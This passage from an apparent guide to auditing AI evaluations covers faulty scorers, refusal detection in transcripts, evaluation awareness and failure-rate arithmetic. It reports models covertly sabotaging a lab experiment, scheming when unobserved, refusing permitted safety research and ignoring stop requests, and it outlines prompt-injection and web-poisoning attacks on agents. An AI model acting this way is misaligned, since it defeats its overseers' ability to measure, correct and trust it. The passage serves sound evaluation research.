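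A faulty answer parser can have the opposite effect and show changes that are not there. For one model on TruthfulQA, the parser could extract an answer from only 44% of responses, and the scorer marked the other 56% as wrong. Edits that changed the model's phrasing also changed how many responses the parser could read, so the apparent sensitivity to format came from the parser. Li and colleagues solved this by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each option, which requires no parsing. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a related problem in scoring data-analysis agents. The scorers never passed a wrong answer in the sample, but they missed many correct ones because the agents' reports were too wordy for reliable extraction.

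The third failure mode is a scorer that departs from the benchmark's own rules, and Li and colleagues found three cases.

- In CrowS-Pairs, which pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, the software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype.
- In TruthfulQA, the software always listed the correct answers first, so a model with a slight preference for early options could get a perfect score.
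- In ToxiGen, the scorer compared the probabilities of two answer words but received only the 50 likeliest words, which usually included neither. It then fell back on the commonest label. Format edits had exactly zero effect, while edits to the point appeared to have an effect of 0.2, which would give an impressive and meaningless ratio of 20.

Li and colleagues introduced the ToxiGen fault while repairing the lost edits. They found it only because they inspected the raw probabilities after a rerun.

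The fourth failure mode is calculating error bars incorrectly. To estimate uncertainty, an auditor can redraw the items at random many times and see how much the result varies. Each original item has to be drawn together with its edited versions, but the early code drew them separately. The evidence for how much this changes the error bars is weak, because it comes from a model the team later dropped and there is no direct comparison of the two methods on the same data.

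In the last case, the measure does not suit the benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias, so a fair model should give the same answer when an edit swaps one demographic group for another. One model's score did not change, which gave it a ratio of zero. That could mean that the model was perfectly fair or that the benchmark was not working, but the model scored only 34% on questions with three options, close to chance, which makes perfect fairness hard to believe. Repairing the scorer could not settle this, because the ratio treats change as a good result even though a fair model should show none on BBQ.

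After the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The sample is one team's code, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete or that other audits fail as often. They recommend that auditors publish a history of the faults they found, including what each false number looked like and how much it changed after the repair. This seems worthwhile because a reader who sees only the final figures can't tell whether anyone looked for such faults.

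### Validating a scorer before a large run

Testers can find most of these faults cheaply on a small pilot, before they pay for thousands of runs.

1. Write down the claim that the score will support, and list the ways a model could respond. If two responses differ in a way that matters to the claim, the scorer must give them different verdicts.
2. Score cases with known answers. These should include the untouched starting state, an empty run, a clear violation and at least two different correct solutions.
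3. Draw transcripts from every model and condition in the pilot, including runs that passed. Have two people label them without seeing the scorer's verdicts.
4. Use some of the labelled transcripts to improve the scorer and keep the rest for a single final test.
5. After every repair, inspect the exact input that the scorer received, and keep a test that fails on the old code.
6. Report how often the scorer errs in each direction, then leave it unchanged for the main run.

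The known cases in step 2 matter even for popular benchmarks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to discard 35 of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench because its parser counted skipped tests as passes. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports pilot runs in which a language model scorer gave credit for empty outputs.

The second correct solution is meant to catch scorers that are too strict. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write scorers for agent tasks. These scorers rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the cases the team examined closely, the models had tried their scorers only on solutions that fitted their assumptions, or had never seen a correct solution pass.

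Rerunning the scorer on the same transcripts cannot replace labelling them, because a scorer can make the same mistakes every time. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a scorer gave identical results on every run but marked 46 correct answers wrong because of their wording. The labels should also be independent of the scorer. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people could see the automatic tool's output when they graded 742 test transcripts, which may have biased their grades towards it.

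Using separate transcripts for the final test gives a fairer measure of how much a repair has improved a scorer. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested a scorer for workplace agents on 284 cases designed to fool it. It judged 178 correctly at first, and 266 after they added harm checks to the tasks that an agent was allowed to complete. A scorer that checks only for completion will miss harm that an agent causes while doing legitimate work.

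#### Correcting for known errors

Once testers know a scorer's error rates, they can correct the overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that dates from 1978. Applied to misconduct, it is

true rate = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of real violations that the scorer flags and q₀ is the share of innocent runs that it clears. Suppose an agent ignores 4% of stop requests, and the scorer catches 90% of violations but also flags 3% of obedient runs. It will report about 6.5%, and nearly half of its flags will be false. The formula gives (0.065 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.90 − 1), which is 4% again.

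The correction depends on accurate estimates of q₀ and q₁, which require many labelled cases. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a reported rate of 30% and a scorer that errs on 10% of one class and 30% of the other, testers need about 200 labelled cases to get a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points. If testers label more flagged runs than unflagged ones, which is sensible when violations are rare, they also have to weight the counts to compensate.

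A single correction can fail when models behave differently. When used to detect any response to the harmful successor, the covert-action detector caught 12% of Opus's responses and all of Gemini's, so a correction based on the average of the two rates would be wrong for both models. The same can happen with two versions of one product. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates a scorer that hides a real improvement because it favours long answers and the better version writes shorter ones. A labelled sample that covers both versions recovers the improvement, even though the scorer's bias is unchanged.

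## Checking from transcripts whether the model took part

Delivery records can show that the trigger reached the model, and a sound scorer can show what the model produced, but the model may still have declined the task or given up on it. In the stop-request test, an agent that answers the reformatting job with "I can't help with that" has no work to stop when the message arrives. Because it edits nothing afterwards, a careless scorer marks it as obedient. In a test of ability, the same refusal is scored as a failure to solve the task. The transcript usually shows whether the model attempted the task, but a large evaluation produces far more text than anyone can read.

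### A study of 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for such runs in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It gave nine models 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag, usually by breaking into a program or a machine. Each model made ten attempts at each task. The agents had a command line, a Python tool, two tools for taking programs apart and a submission tool that only checked proposed flags. They could submit any number of flags. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Whenever a model replied without calling a tool, the harness prompted it to continue.

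The headline results looked sound. Success rose steadily with model release date, and the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once. UK AISI calls the developers A and B and numbers each one's models by release date.

The team began by reading failed attempts at ten of the tasks. Models B4 and B5 sometimes refused outright or ran into policy warnings from their developer. A1, B2 and B3 worked for a while, then declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress without doing anything more. The team calls this a soft refusal. The team learned what to look for from these attempts, but not how common it was.

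Simple counts were enough to show whether B4 took part. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology and a refusal, typically entered through the submission tool. B4 called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt. A check for tool calls alone would have classed the runs full of refusals as very active.

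The soft refusals also showed up in counts. B1, B2 and B3 each included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, while a model that follows the set-up properly includes one in nearly all of them. A1, B2 and B3 wrote commentary with a median length of almost 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or less for the other models. On ten tasks that no model solved, the long messages became more frequent as the attempt went on and coincided with gaps in the tool calls.

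Keyword searches were quick but harder to interpret. One stock refusal sentence appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and 31% of B5's contained a usage-policy flag. A single match doesn't show that the whole run was unusable, because the model may have gone on to do the work.

Soft refusals have no stock wording, so the team used another language model, GPT-4.1, to check each message separately for anything equivalent to a given statement, such as that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. On the ten unsolved tasks, such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3, and in almost none from A4 and B5. The B5 result is consistent with the keyword search because the GPT-4.1 scan measured the share of messages in a small sample, while the search counted every transcript that contained the phrase at least once.

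The scans cost about £300 for 90 transcripts. They worked better on single messages than on whole transcripts. However, they left out the models' reasoning and tool calls, and the team only spot-checked the results.

One fault, unrelated to refusal, was that A3 and A4 used almost no reasoning tokens. The team had set the reasoning models to a high level of reasoning, with up to 4,096 tokens for each message, and B4 and B5 used about as many reasoning tokens as output tokens. It's unclear from the token counts whether the setting never took effect for A3 and A4 or the models had little use for it. Either way, their results don't show what they achieve when they reason at length, although the configuration file would suggest otherwise.

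### What the refusals did to the capability claims

UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted. The evaluation was meant to measure how dangerous the models' cyber skills were, so a low score was reassuring, but a model that refuses a task scores low whatever its skills. A user may also be able to get past a refusal by rewording the request or using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions), which would not give the model skills it lacks. UK AISI thinks B4 might have done much better without the refusals, but it did not repeat the attempts without them and has no estimate of how much better.

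The size of the error depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. The headline figure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If a model refused at random in 30% of its attempts, it would refuse all ten attempts at a given task about six times in a million, so the figure would fall only slightly. If it refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, those tasks would all count as beyond its ability. Testers therefore need the number of refusals for each task as well as the total.

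Runs like B4's don't count as triggered runs when the claim is about ability, because the model never attempted the problem. If the test were measuring whether models refuse harmful requests, the same transcripts would be valid and the refusals would be the result. An auditor therefore needs to write down the target behaviour before labelling refusals.

The nine models were released between February 2024 and May 2025, so the percentages say nothing about current ones.

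### Transcript tools and practice in 2026

Testers can now search and summarise transcripts with tools such as Docent, Inspect Scout and Apollo's Revealer, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) name in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They also note that some prominent leaderboards have begun to publish their logs. The analysis often comes late. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent and found, only after the runs were complete, that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test items among its worked examples.

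Kirgis and colleagues also used transcripts to find faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline section. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed more often than the less capable ones. Two language models then read each transcript, the prompt and the reference answer, but not the verdict, and judged whether the agent should have passed. The team then checked each task by hand and found errors in 25 of the 50. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing them was bound to raise the share somewhat, because the team had used low success as one sign of a faulty task.

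For refusals, the most detailed guide is by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, whose contributors include UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the evaluation group METR. They build a scanner, meaning any automatic method of finding a pattern in transcripts. Their first version searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it missed clear refusals because models word them in so many ways. The second version has a language model sort each whole transcript into one of four classes:

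- no refusal, if the agent makes an earnest attempt
- partial refusal, if it objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, if it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, if it keeps refusing and never attempts the task

The scanner's labels matched a researcher's in 99.0% of 400 samples. However, only one researcher supplied the labels, and after reviewing these results the team revised the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task and claim it is unsolvable. Such a claim can be true, as it would have been on OSWorld's broken website tasks, so an auditor should replay a reference solution before counting it as a refusal.

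Dubois and colleagues also remove empty and incomplete runs before they start. This is sensible for most purposes, but an audit of participation should count those runs first, since the model may have done nothing in some of them.

Scanners for other faults are less reliable. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes four, for leaked answers, broken tools, lucky guesses and unclear answer formats. They found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reading a random sample would probably have missed. But they also overlooked known cases, and their accuracy varied a good deal between benchmarks and between scanning models. To plan how many transcripts to read, the researchers assumed that a scanner would catch only half of the faults and a person 80%.

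One objection to using a language model to read transcripts is that it can have the same faults as any other scorer. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This seems right for outright refusals, but less clearly so for half-hearted attempts. Kirgis and colleagues say the practice has spread slowly because it is costly and there is no penalty for skipping it.

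A small team could still do most of what UK AISI did. Message counts and tool counts are easy to compute for every run. A scanner can then go through the runs with unusual counts and a random sample of the others, and a person can read some from each group, including runs that passed. For the stop-request test, the most useful count would be how many documents the agent had edited before the stop request arrived. If it had edited none, it may never have started the task.

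### Models that recognise a test

A model can also work hard at a task while suspecting that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is a harder problem for an auditor, because every step from the trigger to the verdict may work as intended and the result may still not carry over to real use.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined it in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, as part of a test for sabotage in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which they call Opus 4.5 Preview. In each scenario, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and receives a task that it might object to, such as reducing another model's tendency to preserve itself. The test runs on Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the user and the tool outputs for the model under test. Souly and colleagues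 rebuilt the simulated workplace to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

They found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. However, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused the safety research. A model that openly refuses work cannot secretly sabotage it, so the finding rests on the runs in which the model accepted the work. In versions without a user, both models often called the completion tool before attempting anything, much as B4 had misused its submission tool. The harness then told them to continue, and sometimes they did the task after two or three reminders.

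#### How often the models voiced suspicion

Souly and colleagues first had a language model search the transcripts for any mention of being tested, and people reviewed what it flagged.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include passing and hypothetical mentions of a test, after which the models often carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team could not see its reasoning, so its figure of zero is weak evidence.

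The model running the test could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, which it often did when the tested model refused or became suspicious. Looking only at the final version of each conversation therefore understates how much suspicion there was, so Souly and colleagues report separate results for the final version, any version and the average over all versions.

#### Whether they could tell a test from real use

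The team then asked the models directly. For comparison with real use, they took records of UK AISI's own work with Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulated workplace. Since the tasks matched, a model could identify the simulation only from other cues, such as the tool outputs or the user's manner.

When the models saw a real record and a simulated one side by side, most did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one. The best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. Differences in style may explain part of even that result, because all the real records came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records of its own work.

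With the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell the difference, and they often cited the sensitive, high-stakes subject. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a short account of the same work, concludes that the new software mostly removed the clues in the environment, but not those in the task. Testers can fix clues in the environment, such as one that Dubois and colleagues mention in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, where error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Clues in the task may be unavoidable, because few people ask a deployed model to do anything like these tasks. Souly and colleagues add that if such a task appeared in deployment, the model would probably be just as suspicious, so the test would still fairly represent its behaviour there.

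### Two memos and the same behaviour

The project on scheming, whose scorers had erred in both directions, also varied how obvious it made the test. One memo stated that the model's actions were being logged and reviewed and might inform its retraining. With this memo, models wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation in 60% to 87% of runs. The other memo was a routine pre-launch quality-assurance note that did not mention evaluation or monitoring. With this second memo, the share was 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20% for Gemini Flash and 0% for DeepSeek-R1, based on only ten runs per model.

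After the researchers corrected the scorer, the models took covert action about equally often whether they believed they were in an evaluation or in production, even when the explicit memo had made the test obvious.

The rate of stated awareness depends heavily on the set-up, so the rates of 12.7% for Opus 4.5 Preview and 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro don't establish that Gemini is better at recognising tests.

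#### Recognition may mean that the test missed its target

If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, the testers have exercised only its behaviour under observation. The run is no better evidence of how the model behaves in deployment than a run in which the stop message never arrived.

The best evidence for this reading comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, described in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026). The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being evaluated, and decreased when they introduced it. So at least part of the improvement depended on the models recognising that they were being evaluated.

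A search of transcripts may also miss most cases in which a model recognises that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic interpreted a model's internal activity directly. It found signs that the model took the situation for an evaluation on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. These figures show that the model represented the context, but not that this changed its behaviour.

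#### Recognition may make no difference

The memo comparison supports the other reading, and so does a result from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They put each of twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. If suspecting a test had restrained it, it should have interfered in a clearly smaller share of the 12 runs than of the 8.

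Lynch and colleagues rightly call this weak evidence either way, since the groups are so small. They also note that Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion more often than any other model and carried out nearly all the covert sabotage, so the suspicion and the sabotage may come from the same reaction to the scenario.

The memo result is also hard to interpret when a model takes no covert action under either memo. The model may have no tendency to act covertly, or it may have recognised both situations as tests without saying so. A suitable positive control would be a model known to misbehave only when it believes nobody is watching.

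### What separates the two readings

The stronger way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to vary whether the model recognises it while keeping the task the same. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is less reliable, because whatever made the model suspicious in one run may also have changed its behaviour. That comparison is only slightly better than counting how often the model mentions a test, which can't show whether recognition had an effect.

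Testers can do this through the prompt, but the wording matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to have this trait and measured it by how often the model produced a particular marker. The marker became more frequent when the instructions said that the scenario was an evaluation, and fell close to zero when they said that it was not. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, presumably because developers can evaluate a model that is already in use. A memo that says "production", like the one in the scheming project, may therefore leave much of the suspicion in place.

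Auditors can also edit the reasoning itself. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. To check whether the reasoning caused the difference, they inserted such thoughts at the start of runs that had shown no suspicion, and 10 of the 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. An average effect of zero could therefore mean that the two kinds of suspicion have real but opposite effects on compliance.

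A third method, steering, strengthens a chosen pattern in the model's internal activity. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used steering on GPT-OSS-20b and found that patterns linked to sycophancy, the tendency to please, raised evaluation awareness about as much as patterns linked to scheming. A model that remarks on being tested may be telling the researchers what it expects them to want to hear.

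For the stop-request test, the testers could write two versions of the message, one that looks like an ordinary note from a colleague and one that mentions a compliance check. Suppose the agent stops equally often after both, while a control agent that obeys only when it sees the words "compliance check" scores clearly differently on the two versions. Then the mention of a compliance check probably doesn't affect whether the agent being tested stops. If that agent stops less often after the ordinary note, its score on the compliance-check version is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

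### Restricting the claim

When the evidence can't decide between the readings, testers can still report a narrower claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a procedure for this called TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation. It is based on a quantity they call the Evaluation Differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of some behaviour in contexts that look like a test, and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in contexts that look like deployment. An average over both contexts doesn't show whether the two rates differ. With an equal mix of contexts, a model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in each.

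An auditor first writes the safety claim in measurable form and builds the two sets of contexts. People who don't know which set is which then try to tell them apart, to find the clues that distinguish them. The auditor replays the task in the deployment-like contexts, calculates ED, and removes the suspected clues one at a time to see which matter. The scorer must treat the same response the same way in both contexts, or a fault in the scorer will look like a change in the model. Finally, the auditor assigns the claim to one of four classes. The examples in this table apply these classes to the stop-request test.

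| Claim | Class | What can still be said |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can ignore a stop request | Stable | The claim holds for the conditions tested |
| The agent ignores 4% of stop requests in use, but its behaviour differs between contexts | Degraded | It ignored 4% in the test, which limits the plausible range in use but does not fix it |
| The agent ignores at most 10% in use, but tests suppress the behaviour strongly | Inverted | The claim holds only for test-like contexts |
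| Any claim about use, with no way to estimate ED | Undetermined | The claim is weakened until someone obtains the missing evidence |

An invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues shows the arithmetic for the third class. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10% in deployment. Other evidence suggests that ED is about −0.20. The deployment rate is then about 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%, so the claim fails even though the test appeared to support it.

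Under TRACE, the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research supports the claim that training reduced covert behaviour in the reported test conditions, but not the claim that the reduction will last in deployment, because nobody had replayed the tasks in deployment-like contexts.

Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to incidents that others had already published, so we don't know how well it works in a new audit. The hardest part is choosing the deployment-like contexts. A developer who chooses alone could pick contexts in which the difference happens to be small, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to challenge the choice. Some tasks occur only as tests, so no reasonable choice exists for them.

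By these rules, the sabotage result from Souly and colleagues holds for their scenarios but doesn't establish a rate of sabotage in real laboratories. The memo comparison supports a slightly broader claim because it varied the context and found no change. But both contexts were simulated, so it supports a claim only about how models behave when a simulated memo says "production", and they may behave differently in real deployments.

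## Failure rates over all runs and over triggered runs

Testers can calculate a failure rate over all runs or over only the triggered runs, which are those that tested the target behaviour. Suppose they give an agent the stop-request test 500 times. In 400 runs the agent never receives the request, because it finishes early or the message isn't delivered. It ignores the request in 20 of the remaining 100 runs, so it fails in 4% of all runs and 20% of triggered runs. Both figures are correct, but "the agent ignores 4% of stop requests" would be false, because it received only 100 requests.

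### How the two rates are related

A simple identity links them:

overall rate = trigger rate × rate in triggered runs + (1 − trigger rate) × rate in untriggered runs

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.04.

The second half of the sum, which covers untriggered runs, should be zero, since an agent can't ignore a request it never received. Any violations the scorer reports in these runs are scoring errors, so the runs serve as a negative control. Because such errors inflate the overall rate, it is safer to count failures in the triggered runs directly than to divide the overall rate by the trigger rate. If the scorer wrongly flags 3% of the untriggered runs, the overall rate becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 6.4%. Dividing that by the trigger rate of 0.2 gives 32%, although the agent ignored only 20% of the requests it received.

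The overall rate also changes with the trigger rate, even when the agent stays the same. If the testers send the message earlier and 400 of the 500 runs are triggered, an agent that still ignores one request in five has an overall rate of 16%. Anyone comparing this with the earlier 4% would think the agent had become four times as disobedient.

### Exposure and response in web research agents

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports both rates and the trigger rate that connects them. The researchers tested agents that search the web and write a report with sources. They intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added a short text promoting an invented product or business to a chosen page, so no live web page changed. The agent counted as exposed if its searches returned that page, and the attack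 counted as successful if the report mentioned the invented name.

| System and questions | Runs with exposure | Mentions, all runs | Mentions, exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, 11 topics | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM, 11 topics | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink, 11 topics | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Co-STORM, medical supplements | 21.5% | 10.0% | 46.5% |

The names were invented, so an agent could learn one only through exposure, and no report mentioned a name without it. The untriggered term is therefore zero, and the overall rate is the product of the other two columns.

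The last row comes from 460 questions about supplements, of which 99 led to exposure and 46 to a mention. Once exposed, Co-STORM repeated the invented name almost as often as it did on the other topics, although the overall rate makes it look three times as safe on supplements. If exposure had stayed at 60.6%, the overall rate would have been about 28%, so nearly all of the drop in that rate came from searches that didn't return the page. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the greater variety of the supplement questions, which fits this breakdown.

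The failure rate over all runs estimates how often users would receive a bad recommendation from this particular attack. A developer who wants to know whether the agent can be trusted with a doctored page needs the rate over only the runs where the agent saw the page, because another attacker might choose a page that comes up more often.

An agent's rate given exposure can change, though, when its exposure rate changes. When the added text appeared on every page of a chosen online community instead of a single page, OmniThink's exposure rate rose from 57.4% to 86.4%, but its rate given exposure fell from 37.8% to 23.1%. Its overall rate fell slightly, to 20.0%, whereas multiplying the old 37.8% by the new exposure rate would have predicted 33%. Possibly the additional pages were less relevant to the questions, so OmniThink, which selects passages by relevance, used them less.

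For three of the topics, at least one system had no exposed runs. In their table of conditional rates, Zhang and colleagues put a dash in those cells, where a zero would have looked like perfect resistance.

### What zero failures can rule out

Zero failures can still leave room for a substantial failure rate, and how much room depends on the number of triggered runs. If an agent ignores requests at a true rate p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n triggered runs is

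(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be rarer still. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no run fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.6% for 500 runs and 7.2% for 40 runs. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which gives 0.6% and 7.5%.

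Suppose the testers record no ignored requests in 500 runs, of which only 40 were triggered. They can say with 95% confidence that the agent ignores a request in at most 0.6% of runs like these, and that it ignores at most 7.2% of the requests it receives. These bounds are consistent because 8% of the runs were triggered, and 8% of 7.2% is about 0.6%. But a reader who mistakes the first bound for a limit on the share of requests ignored will put that limit at a twelfth of its actual value. To lower the bound for triggered runs to 0.6%, the testers would need 500 triggered runs with no ignored requests, or about 6,250 runs in total at the same trigger rate.

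The fast agent had no triggered runs, so n is zero and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every value of p. Its clean result therefore doesn't rule out any failure rate over triggered runs, and the upper bound is 100%.

The formula assumes independent runs. Ten runs on each of four tasks provide less information than one run on each of forty tasks, because an agent that obeys once on a given task will probably do so again. With only four tasks, the true bound is therefore higher than 7.2%, possibly much higher.

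### Net and effective success rates in METAPI

Security researchers have encountered this problem when testing indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) build such tests from existing capability benchmarks in *METAPI*. They record an ordinary run of each task and pick a piece of outside text that the agent read, such as an email. They then rerun the task from the start with the attacker's instructions added to that text and a defence in place. The agent may take a different route the second time and never open the email.

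They therefore report two rates, using S for the number of successful attacks, N for the number of all attacks, and U for the number of attacks that definitely never reached the chosen position.

net rate = S / N

effective rate = S / (N − U)

The table gives a selection of the results. AppWorld tests agents on everyday apps, and VitaBench tests them in customer service.

| Benchmark and defence | Net rate | Effective rate |
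|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, no defence | 24/48 = 50.0% | 24/41 = 58.5% |
| AppWorld, PromptArmor | 17/48 = 35.4% | 17/48 = 35.4% |
| AppWorld, Meta-SecAlign | 1/48 = 2.1% | 1/4 = 25.0% |
| VitaBench, Meta-SecAlign | 10/85 = 11.8% | 10/28 = 35.7% |
| AppWorld, CaMeL | 0/48 = 0% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, CaMeL | 0/45 = 0% | 0/0, undefined |

Meta-SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions in outside material. Its AppWorld results provide very little evidence about its resistance to attacks, because 44 of the 48 attacks never reached it. The net rate of 2.1% includes those 44, so it isn't good evidence that the training nearly always works. One of the four attacks that did reach the model succeeded, but four are far too few for a useful estimate (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%), so the 25% shouldn't replace the 2.1% as a headline.

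The attacks probably missed because the model was weak, and an agent that goes wrong early in a task opens fewer emails. Without any attack, this small Llama model scored 22.9% on the AppWorld tasks, while the undefended agent, which used a different and stronger model, scored 82.5%.

CaMeL replaces the usual agent with one that writes a program from the user's request before reading any outside material. On Terminal-Bench, none of the 45 attacks reached the chosen position, so the effective rate is undefined. CaMeL also completed none of those tasks when there was no attack, and an agent that did nothing would have had the same net rate of zero. On AppWorld, 20 attacks reached the position and none succeeded, which would give an upper bound of about 14% on the effective rate. That bound may be too low, because in this set-up CaMeL could read a second version of a tool's output that lacked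 the planted text. Wang and colleagues rightly warn that the zeros don't show that CaMeL received every attack and resisted it.

#### What the effective rate leaves in

If a defence deletes an attack after it reaches the agent, the attack still counts in the denominator of the effective rate. It should, because dropping such attacks would remove the defence's successes. PromptArmor, which deletes suspicious passages, has equal net and effective rates on AppWorld because all 48 attacks reached the chosen text.

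The effective rate's denominator also includes attacks where the run crashed or the records don't show whether the agent reached the text. These count as unsuccessful, so the effective rate can still be lower than the rate in triggered runs. The choice of denominator matters even without a defence. On Terminal-Bench, 20 of the 45 attacks on the undefended agent succeeded, a net rate of 44%. The effective rate is 53%, because it excludes 7 attacks that never reached the position. Only 30 of the 45 attacks produced a usable verdict, and dividing by those would give 67%.

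The net rate is also useful because it measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded from start to finish. But a defence can lower it just by changing which emails the agent opens, and that improvement probably wouldn't last. An attacker who knew which emails the defended agent opens would put the instructions in one of those.

### When the agent's conduct decides which runs remain

The failure rate over triggered runs seems to be a better measure of how an agent responds than the rate over all runs, but this depends on why the other runs were not triggered.

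If the harness lost 400 of the 500 messages at random, for instance through a network fault, the remaining 100 runs are a fair sample of all 500. Dropping the other 400 only reduces the amount of data, and the estimate of 20% has a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. The loss counts as random if it is unrelated to how the agent would have responded, which may not be true of a fault that mostly affects long runs.

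The agent's own behaviour can also cause the loss. Suppose it finishes simple folders within ninety seconds, so it is still working when the message arrives only if the folder is messy. The 20% is then its rate on messy folders. It may be more or less willing to stop on simple ones, but the triggered runs can't show which.

The bias is worse if the same tendency makes the agent both miss requests and disobey them. Suppose all 500 messages reach the agent's inbox, which its instructions tell it to check. It opens the inbox in 100 runs and ignores the message in 20 of them. In the other 400, it never looks and keeps working to the end. A tester who counts only the runs in which the agent read the message will select its most cooperative runs and report a failure rate of 20%. Since the harness delivered every message, all 500 runs belong in the denominator, and the agent failed to comply in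 420 of them, or 84%.

#### All patients assigned, or only those treated

Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients in a trial don't take the treatment they were randomly assigned. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, including those who never took the drug. An as-treated analysis groups patients by what they took. Suppose the sickest patients give up a new drug because they can't tolerate it. Those who keep taking it were healthier to begin with, so they will do better than the placebo group even if the drug is useless.

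The intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error because patients were assigned to groups at random, but it measures the effect of prescribing the drug rather than the effect of taking it. Dividing failures by all 500 runs is like the intention-to-treat analysis, and dividing by the 100 triggered runs is like analysing only the patients who took the drug.

Patients who don't take a drug usually make it look weaker, so including them is the cautious choice in a trial meant to show that the drug works. In a safety test, untriggered runs make the agent look more obedient, so including them understates the risk. Counting every patient also preserves the balance that random assignment creates between a trial's groups, but a single rate over 500 runs has no second group. A tester therefore can't call the 4% conservative just because medical trials count everyone.

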